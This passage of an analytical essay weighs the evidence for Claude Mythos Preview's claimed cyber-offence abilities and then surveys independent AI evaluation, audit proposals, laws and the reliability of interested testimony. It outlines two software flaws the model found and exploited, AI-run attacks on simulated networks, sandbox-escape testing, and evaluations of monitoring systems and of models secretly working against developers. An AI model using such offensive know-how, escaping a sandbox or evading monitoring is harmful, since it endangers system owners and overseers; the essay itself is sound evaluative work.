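Anthropic claimed a large improvement in Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws in programs and to exploit them, which means building attacks that work. Anthropic's researchers give examples of both in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

The subtlest find is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which ranges of bytes have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range was plausible but did not check the start. This is usually harmless, but the numbers that label the bytes restart from zero after about four billion. An attacker can therefore choose a start so far from the real data that it counts as both below and above the bytes OpenBSD is waiting for. OpenBSD then deletes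 the only entry in a list, tries to attach a new entry to nothing, and crashes. Mythos Preview found the flaw during a search of a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000.

Mythos Preview showed its skill at exploitation with a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system. Part of FreeBSD's file-sharing service could copy up to 400 bytes from a stranger's message into a space with room for 96, so an attacker could overwrite 304 bytes of neighbouring memory. The model found the flaw and wrote an attack that takes complete control of the server. The attack was too long for one message, so the model split it across six.

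Anthropic's most dramatic figures are about exploitation. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Details in the system card make this result less dramatic. The test used Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox (a barrier that confines a program) or its other outer defences. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws. In all, Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws, and Opus 4.6 exploited one.

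Carlini and colleagues also report failures, which Anthropic had little reason to invent. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model could not break in from another computer, though it did find ways for someone with an ordinary account to take full control.

### Claims that nobody could check

Anthropic asked readers to take most of its findings on trust. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. To partly make up for this, Anthropic published hashes of some of its reports. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document, and any change to the document changes the string. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the report existed in exactly that form in April. Until then, readers can't use the hash to check whether the flaw is real or serious. Anthropic promised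 to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

The figure of "thousands" is also partly an extrapolation. Contractors hired by Anthropic had reviewed 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with its rating of a flaw's severity in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Anthropic assumed the remaining reports would hold up about as well.

Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* cites an analysis by the news site Tom's Hardware, which found the claim overblown because it relied on fewer than 200 reviewed reports. The main problem is how the reports were chosen. Anthropic says it sends the highest-severity flaws to its contractors, so the model's ratings may be less reliable for the rest. If Anthropic had picked 198 reports at random, the margin of error on the 89% would be only about 4 percentage points.

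### Could small models do the same?

AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding software flaws, tested eight much cheaper models on Anthropic's showcased examples. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. Only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, and another came close.

Mythos Preview had faced a much harder task, because it had to search whole programs. AISLE gave the models only the relevant piece of code, with some context, and asked whether it was safe. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, points out that the OpenBSD prompt also told the models to consider what happens when the numbers wrap round, which is the key to the flaw. Fort acknowledges that the experiment does not show that small models can find and exploit such flaws on their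 own.

A reader then noticed that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in code where it had been fixed. AISLE showed the repaired code to six models, three times each. Only one gave the right answer every time, and three raised a false alarm every time.

False alarms matter a great deal when a model searches a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of which contain a serious flaw. A model that flags all 10, along with 20% of the sound functions, will produce 2,008 warnings, so someone would have to check about 200 warnings for every real flaw. Fort accepts this and argues that the software around the model has to filter out the false alarms.

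Two further experiments had different results. Semgrep, which sells tools for scanning code, told stronger models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which files to search. None of them found either flaw, according to the essay. But AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that a simple scanner built around small models detected the FreeBSD flaw with no hint about where to look. According to the essay, AISLE does not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw this way. Elicitation may explain the different results, since the two companies built different software around their models.

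AISLE's work is good evidence that cheap models with good search software can find some of the easier flaws, but it isn't evidence that those models equal Mythos Preview, because AISLE did not run them side by side with it on unfamiliar code.

The critics have interests too. AISLE benefits if customers believe that the search software matters more than the model. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called the announcement a marketing stunt and relied mainly on AISLE's research. He appears to be an adviser to AISLE, according to the essay.

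### The government's test

AISI ran its own tests of Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks in AISI's standard hacking tests, where the goal is to find a hidden string, and that no model could complete any tasks at that level before April 2025.

Each of these tasks tests a narrow skill, but a real attack requires many steps in sequence, so AISI also tested Mythos Preview on the 32-step simulated company network later used to test Kimi K3 in July. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. But it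 got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no defenders monitoring them and lacked common protective software, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

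Anthropic's system card includes very similar results from unnamed outside testers. It lists the same limits and adds one more, which is that the model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Anthropic therefore disclosed the weak points in the outside evidence, but not in the announcement that most people read.

### How much can ten attempts show?

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Both scores look like large improvements, but with only ten attempts, luck could have affected them considerably.

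A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, it runs from about 7% to 65%. A model would have about a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times if its true rate were 7%, and about the same chance of succeeding three times or fewer if its true rate were 65%. For 6 successes in 10 attempts, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

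The two intervals overlap widely, so the older version could have been as good as the newer one. Together, the two versions took over the company network in nine of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, chance alone would split those nine successes three to six or more unevenly about 37% of the time. The results on Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely, because the older version never completed it.

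The bottom of the range is more useful than the middle for judging the danger. Even if the older version's true success rate was only 7%, an attacker who could try ten times would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. At a real company, though, the early failures might alert someone, which could not happen in AISI's test.

The intervals cover only chance variation between attempts on the same network. They can't show how the model would do on another company's network, and AISI had only two simulations.

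### Two versions with one name

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also took over the company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The tie led to headlines such as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Sceptics then asked why GPT-5.5, which was publicly available, had not caused the disaster that Anthropic seemed to fear from its own model.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces much of this dispute to confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. Some comparisons used an early version, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners had received a stronger version on April 7, but AISI did not report on that version until May. Sceptics could therefore correctly say that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview, even though the model Anthropic had given its partners was better.

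Readers who took the April failures as limits of the partners' model were also mistaken. Quinn, for instance, thought the failure on Cooling Tower suggested a lack of skill in complex networks. But AISI had warned against reading much into the result, and the version partners already had could complete the simulation. Anthropic could have prevented much of the confusion by giving the versions different names.

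Old benchmarks also didn't show the difference between the models. Mythos Preview had a perfect score on the 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran. The gap is clearer on ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome flaws, where Mythos Preview reached the most serious stage on 16 to 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 on one or two, according to the essay on whether the claims were overstated.

### About seven months ahead at exploitation

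In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that partners used was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Epoch AI considers this clear evidence of a large advance in exploitation. The evidence for an advance is strong, but its size is uncertain, and the two models' intervals overlap between 3 and 5 months. The index includes scores that developers published for their own models, and one of Mythos Preview's biggest jumps came on a benchmark that Anthropic built. Another came on AISI's simulated networks, so the finding does not depend only on Anthropic's claims.

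### Did it find more flaws, or did people search harder?

Epoch AI knew of no benchmark that could still distinguish between the best models' ability to find flaws in source code, so it counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

These organisations were also searching much harder than before. Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million worth of use of the model, and OpenAI was supporting a similar effort. An organisation that searches ten times as hard will usually find more flaws, even with an old model. Readers can't tell how much of the rise came from Mythos Preview's ability without knowing how many flaws each model finds for the same money.

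Some users were impressed. The essay credits Mythos Preview with 271 of the 423 security fixes in Firefox in April. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI warns that Anthropic's partners are not neutral, because they received free use of the model.

XBOW, an offensive security company, had ten experts examine Mythos Preview. The model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller than XBOW's chart suggests at first sight, because the chart shows the odds of finding a flaw rather than the success rate. The odds were about 11 to 1 for Mythos Preview and 7.5 to 1 for GPT-5.5, which are success rates of about 92% and 88%.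 XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

The most modest result came from curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. In the spring, its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received the results of a Mythos Preview scan, which listed five security flaws. Curl's maintainers accepted only one, which was of low severity. Other AI tools had already found a dozen or more, though Stenberg concedes that those may have been easier to find. He saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was noticeably better than the earlier tools and called the fuss over it a marketing success.

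Defenders of the model reply that curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so few flaws may have remained. This argument has weakened, because many flaws were evidently still there to find at the start of 2026. By late October, *Curl Haxx Curl*, a page on the vulnerability tracker stack.watch, listed 69 curl flaws for the year, compared with 9 for all of 2025. The page does not show who found them or how many were still unknown when Mythos Preview scanned the code, so it can't show how many the model missed.

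A single scan is also a poor test of what the model can find with persistence. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs.

Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. Its skill at exploitation helps, because building a working attack confirms that a flaw is real. These advantages could make a large practical difference, since people have to check whatever a model reports.

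### What AISI added

AISI could supply a result that neither Anthropic nor its critics could. It had early access to Mythos Preview, wrote its own tests, and had Anthropic's and OpenAI's models attack the same network with up to 100 million tokens each. If Anthropic had run the same attacks, people would have had reason to doubt the results because it had an interest in them. Many critics had no way to run the attacks. AISLE tested other models, and Stenberg had the results of one scan. AISI found that Mythos Preview was a real advance, which weakened the theory that the claims were only marketing. It also found, less favorably for Anthropic, that GPT-5.5 did about as well as the early version of Mythos Preview.

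But AISI did not test the claim that drew the most attention, that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in real software. Its simulations could not confirm that claim because their builders had planted the weaknesses in them. The simulations also could not show what the model would do against a company that was defending itself.

AISI also could not settle whether Anthropic was right to restrict the model. That depends on how fast defenders can repair their software and how soon attackers get a tool as good. Epoch AI thought a wide release would probably have forced organisations to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. By July, Kimi K3, an open-weight model, could take over AISI's simulated company network in one of ten attempts, which is some evidence of how much time the restriction could give defenders.

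AISI could contribute only because Anthropic let it in, which the company did not do for Mythos 5.1 in September. On Mythos Preview, the evidence for each of Anthropic's claims stands as follows:

| Anthropic's claim | Who supported it | What remained unshown |
|---|---|---|
| The model found thousands of serious, unknown flaws | Anthropic's contractors, for 198 reports; Mozilla, for Firefox | Whether the unreviewed reports are as serious as the model judged |
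| It is far better than earlier models at exploiting flaws | Epoch AI, from about fifteen benchmarks | The size of the lead, which could be 3 months or 13 |
| It is far better at finding flaws | XBOW, compared with Opus 4.6 | Whether it finds more than rival models for the same money |
| It can carry out a whole network attack by itself | AISI, on two simulated networks | Whether it could beat active defenders |
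| It was too dangerous for general release | Epoch AI, in part | What attackers would have done with it, and how much time the restriction gained |

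## Can admitted outside evaluators or new laws remove the conflict of interest?

Anthropic let AISI test Mythos Preview in April but did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 in September. As long as a developer can choose whether to grant access, outside testing can only partly make up for the developer's conflict of interest. The developer's control depends on who chooses the evaluator, who pays, who decides what the evaluator may see, and who can stop publication. Under Gujarat's reform, factories no longer chose or paid their evaluators.

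In September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Later that month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which lists independent evaluation among four safety measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it does not specify how the evaluations should work, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, so the companies and the evaluators had to negotiate that themselves.

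### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

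Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can make METR remove information in narrow, predefined categories, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three. Evaluators in the middle tier will see less than METR but will not need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, needs that approval.

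Anthropic chose METR but does not pay it. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no fees, though AI companies give it free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. In August METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would survive financially but would lose access it can't buy elsewhere.

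Two unnamed people told Reuters that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic replied that the Reuters report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones.

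### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR had already been studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also thought, with much less confidence, that AI explained most of the acceleration.

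Anthropic did not change the main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

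Anthropic could redact anything in this report that was not already public, a broader right than the one it announced in October. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the work was separate from the new arrangement, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Later reports may therefore contain more evidence. McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the danger.

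British MPs asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4, giving the same reasons as McCandlish (White, 2026). The Commons business committee replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026). The risk of helping competitors is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that promises confidentiality, unless Anthropic expects a leak.

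It is unclear whether METR's conclusion hurt Anthropic. Rapid self-improvement is alarming, but it also suggests to investors that the company's products will improve quickly, and Anthropic was about to sell shares. Because METR has no shares to sell, its involvement makes the claim more credible.

METR has also published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later, so this criticism at least did not end the relationship.

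Access also lets an evaluator compare what a company says in public with what it writes in private. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

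### OpenAI's four agreements

On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements that OpenAI signed on November 16 offer much less. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, on four agreed claims |
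| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run; a broader second assessment still needs agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

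Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than auditing. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, but Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence.

OpenAI has promised Apollo that it will not withhold data just because the data is unfavourable. It may still withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can redact confidential details, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect those conclusions.

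Conversations with employees are more restricted. Apollo may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects to such limits because employees help evaluators find their blind spots. In October, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

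Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it may also keep an employee's account of a problem out of the report if OpenAI won't confirm it and no document records it. Apollo can at least say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

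The choice of subjects restricts the evaluators more than the redactions do, because OpenAI has nothing to redact on a subject that nobody examines. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies and commitments.

OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase. It told NPR that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. These answers are reasonable for a pilot, but Altman had promised more.

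### Pressure without a veto

An evaluator may also voluntarily soften a report to keep its access. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research came close to admitting this after they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

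The two organisations then edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting investigators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Because both organisations depend on a reputation for independence, this admission is good evidence that the pressure exists, though it doesn't show how different the report would have been without it.

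In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the investigation. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm.

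The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job, and he believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking the company's intellectual property, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

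Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have their own reputations to defend. But both accounts involve contact with outside safety organisations, so even if OpenAI's version is true, the remaining employees may become more careful about talking to evaluators. OpenAI's list of approved employees may help a little, because people on it know they are allowed to talk.

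Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR, but it has not done so entirely. Two weeks later, METR published the results of a three-week attack that revealed several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. In November, OpenAI signed the new agreement, though the first assessment under it is narrower than METR had proposed.

### Formal audits

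In January 2026, before any of these arrangements existed, Brundage and colleagues proposed regular audits of the leading AI companies. Auditors would use confidential information to check each company's claims about safety and security, and would examine its practices as well as its models. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

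| Level | How auditors would work | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They rely heavily on information from the company and mostly examine particular systems | A system has the reported properties, provided the company's information is right |
| AAL-2 | They see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess company-wide risks | The company's wider safety practices support its claims, though some trust is still necessary |
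| AAL-3 | They take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of systems and processes | The claims hold up with much less reliance on the company's word |
| AAL-4 | They can rule out significant deception by the company | The company has not misled the auditors about anything important |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, the best of current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI, and they want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. METR's access at Anthropic seems to go beyond AAL-1, while OpenAI's agreements, which cover single claims or training runs, seem closer to it. Neither arrangement lets a reader rule out that the company hid something.

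The proposal would also set standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and make people wait before moving between auditing and industry. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on ways to make auditors depend less on the companies they audit, and a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the board that supervises the auditors of American listed companies. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain from a larger market for audits but would also have to follow the stricter rules.

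Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examine a related idea in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. An independent verification organisation (IVO) would be a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. Its findings would apply only to the version and use it checked. For instance, a model that passed as an aid for writing emails would need a separate check before an employer used it to screen job applicants.

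Kalkar and colleagues warn that industry could capture these bodies. Independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few rich companies, which largely decide what evaluators test, who does the testing and what the public sees. Kalkar and colleagues see the "embedded" evaluator as an early sign of the problem, because it makes testing on the company's terms seem normal. One remedy they discuss is to separate payment from evaluation by paying evaluators from a fund, much as Gujarat's experiment did. Chowdhury runs a company that evaluates AI, so she too has an interest in how this market develops.

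Their warning is persuasive about choice and access but less so about publication, since METR has published criticism while working on Anthropic's terms.

### What the law requires now

A law can take some of these decisions away from developers, but most of the American measures Kalkar and colleagues list do not yet do so.

| Measure | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Lets a state commission study whether IVOs would be useful |
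| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Starts a pilot with up to five IVOs, which test systems against state standards |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits of catastrophic risk from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | Lets qualified organisations earn official status as IVOs |
| California AB 1405 | Companion to SB 813 | Requires AI auditors to register by 2029 |
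| Ohio HB 628 | Proposed December 2025 | Would create a voluntary IVO licence |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Draft, June 2026 | Would have CAISI license most IVOs for frontier models |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Proposed July 2026 | Would require large frontier developers to undergo an assessment every six months by licensed IVOs |

California's new framework may help customers recognise a competent evaluator, but it does not require any developer to hire an IVO, so a company that dislikes evaluation can go without it. An earlier California law, SB 53, has required large developers since January 2026 to publish their safety policies and summaries of their risk assessments, but developers still run the tests and hold the underlying evidence.

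Illinois goes further and will require large developers to undergo audits from 2028. An audit requirement alone doesn't stop a company from picking a lenient auditor, as Gujarat's factories did for years, so much will depend on who qualifies as an auditor and who chooses the auditor.

The two federal proposals would put the government in charge of licensing evaluators, which would reduce developers' power over who may evaluate them. But the licensing body would be either CAISI or its parent, the Commerce Department, so an administration that wants American AI to dominate could influence which evaluators qualify.

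Developers also try to influence the laws. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress as a variation on the FRONTIER AI Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Mowshowitz was not convinced it would be better than no federal law. Amodei responded to criticism of the bill by listing steps Anthropic had taken for safety to its own disadvantage, including its support for SB 53.

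The European Union's AI Act makes the largest change to who controls the evidence. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access, including to source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike AISI, the Commission therefore does not need the developer's consent. But it must protect trade secrets, so the public may still see only part of what it finds.

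Courts can also force companies to hand over documents. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Unlike Apollo, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce evidence the company would prefer to withhold.

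### A separate British regulator

In November 2026 the Commons business committee's report *Guardrails for Growth* recommended similar powers for Britain. It calls for a new regulator and an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The proposals are not yet law, but they would let the regulator require independent checks of developers' claims, pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service.

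The committee lists ten weaknesses in current protections, including no legal powers to access models, no mandatory incident reports and too little protection for whistleblowers. Former employees told MPs that contracts and financial pressures can discourage staff from raising concerns. Protecting whistleblowers would support the other measures, because even evaluators with full legal access need to know where to look, and staff can tell them.

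AISI would remain separate and supply technical evidence, while ministers would decide which risks are acceptable. This separation would let AISI keep helping developers fix problems without also having to punish them, and a regulator with its own powers would not have to protect AISI's relationships with them. The government has so far done less than the committee wants. 10 Downing Street asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which leaves the decision with the companies.

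### Objections and replies

The strongest practical objection is that evaluators would see trade secrets, since the details that explain how dangerous a model is may also help a competitor build one. Companies have proposed having their own employees watch evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Being watched would make it harder for evaluators to talk privately with staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises. The board, and sometimes regulators, would get the complete report, and the public would get a shorter version. Someone other than the developer and its chosen evaluator could then check the evidence, though readers of the public version could not.

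Evaluators can also be targets for theft. In March attackers stole a key METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May others probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and increased its security spending. Working on a developer's own computers, as METR now does at Anthropic, should reduce the danger because fewer secrets have to leave the developer.

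Few people have the skills to do these audits, and they are expensive to hire. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and if the law suddenly required many more audits, there might not be enough competent auditors. Illinois has allowed time to train auditors by starting in 2028. Kalkar and colleagues would limit demand by requiring an IVO only where the possible harm is serious and existing checks are not enough.

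Developers may object that evaluations slow down releases, but frequent releases also make evaluation results go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than 11 weeks apart. With an assessment every six months, as the FRONTIER AI Act proposes, a flagship model could be released and replaced between assessments, while a full assessment of every version could delay minor improvements. Brundage and colleagues would combine occasional deep audits with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents.

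The Commons committee replies that safeguards would give businesses the confidence to adopt AI. Using OECD productivity estimates, it calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but this does not show that regulation would increase the gain.

A regulator that can stop training or block a release could abuse that power or make costly mistakes. The American order that took Fable 5 offline in June shows how quickly a government can act on disputed evidence. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers decide which risks justify intervention, so that evaluators could not expand their own remit. The British committee would leave that choice to ministers who answer to Parliament. Both proposals limit the power of unelected experts but offer less protection against a minister who wants to favour a domestic company or punish an unpopular one. To guard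 against that, a developer would need the right to challenge the decision in court.

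## How much should a known motive lower belief in a claim?

METR now works inside Anthropic, and the European Commission can demand access to models, but the public will often see their conclusions without the evidence. Readers will therefore keep judging many claims partly by who makes them, which logic textbooks often call a mistake.

### Arguments and testimony

An *ad hominem* argument answers a claim by attacking the person who makes it. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, notes that introductions to logic typically treat this as a fallacy of relevance. In the circumstantial variety, the attacker alleges that a selfish motive or a dogmatic bias lies behind the other person's view, as in "OpenAI would say that, because it sells the model." On the textbook view, a reader should look at OpenAI's evidence and ignore its revenue.

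Readers can set a company's motive aside when they can check its argument for themselves. If a company publishes a mathematical proof, a mathematician can check each step, and the company's share price has no bearing on whether the proof is valid. But when OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, nearly all readers have only OpenAI's word for it, so they have to consider how reliable OpenAI is as a source.

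Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the example of someone resting in a parked car, eyes closed, who hears a voice naming the make and colour of each passing car. The listener has some reason to believe the voice, but then looks up and sees that the speaker is blindfolded and facing away from the road. The listener has learned nothing about the cars, but no longer has any reason to believe the descriptions.

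A motive can weaken testimony in the same way. Bondy (2016), in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, points out that speakers often ask listeners to take the premises of an argument on trust. Listeners can normally do so, because people are generally truthful when they have nothing to gain. A vested interest undermines that presumption, so a listener with no other evidence may reasonably stay sceptical about the premises. Bondy doubts that a personal attack could ever count against the inference from premises to conclusion.

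Many safety documents contain both reported scores and reasoning. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case, for instance, could find gaps in its reasoning without deciding whether to trust the company. The company's motive is a reason to be careful with the scores it reported, but not a reason to reject its reasoning.

### Putting a number on a motive

Bayes' rule shows how far a report should change a belief. It is simplest to use with odds, where 1 to 3 means a 25% chance.

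**odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 8 means the report strongly supports the claim. A ratio of 1 means the report should not change the reader's belief, because the reader was equally likely to hear it either way.

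Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 3, or 25%, that a new model can do a company's accounts unaided. A neutral tester says yes with probability 0.8 if the model can and 0.1 if it can't. A yes from the tester therefore multiplies the odds by 8 (0.8/0.1), to 8 to 3, or about 73%. The seller says yes with probability 0.95 if the model can and 0.6 if it can't, so a yes from the seller multiplies the odds by only about 1.6 and raises the reader's belief to about 35%.

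The same result is easier to see with 400 models, 100 of which have the ability:

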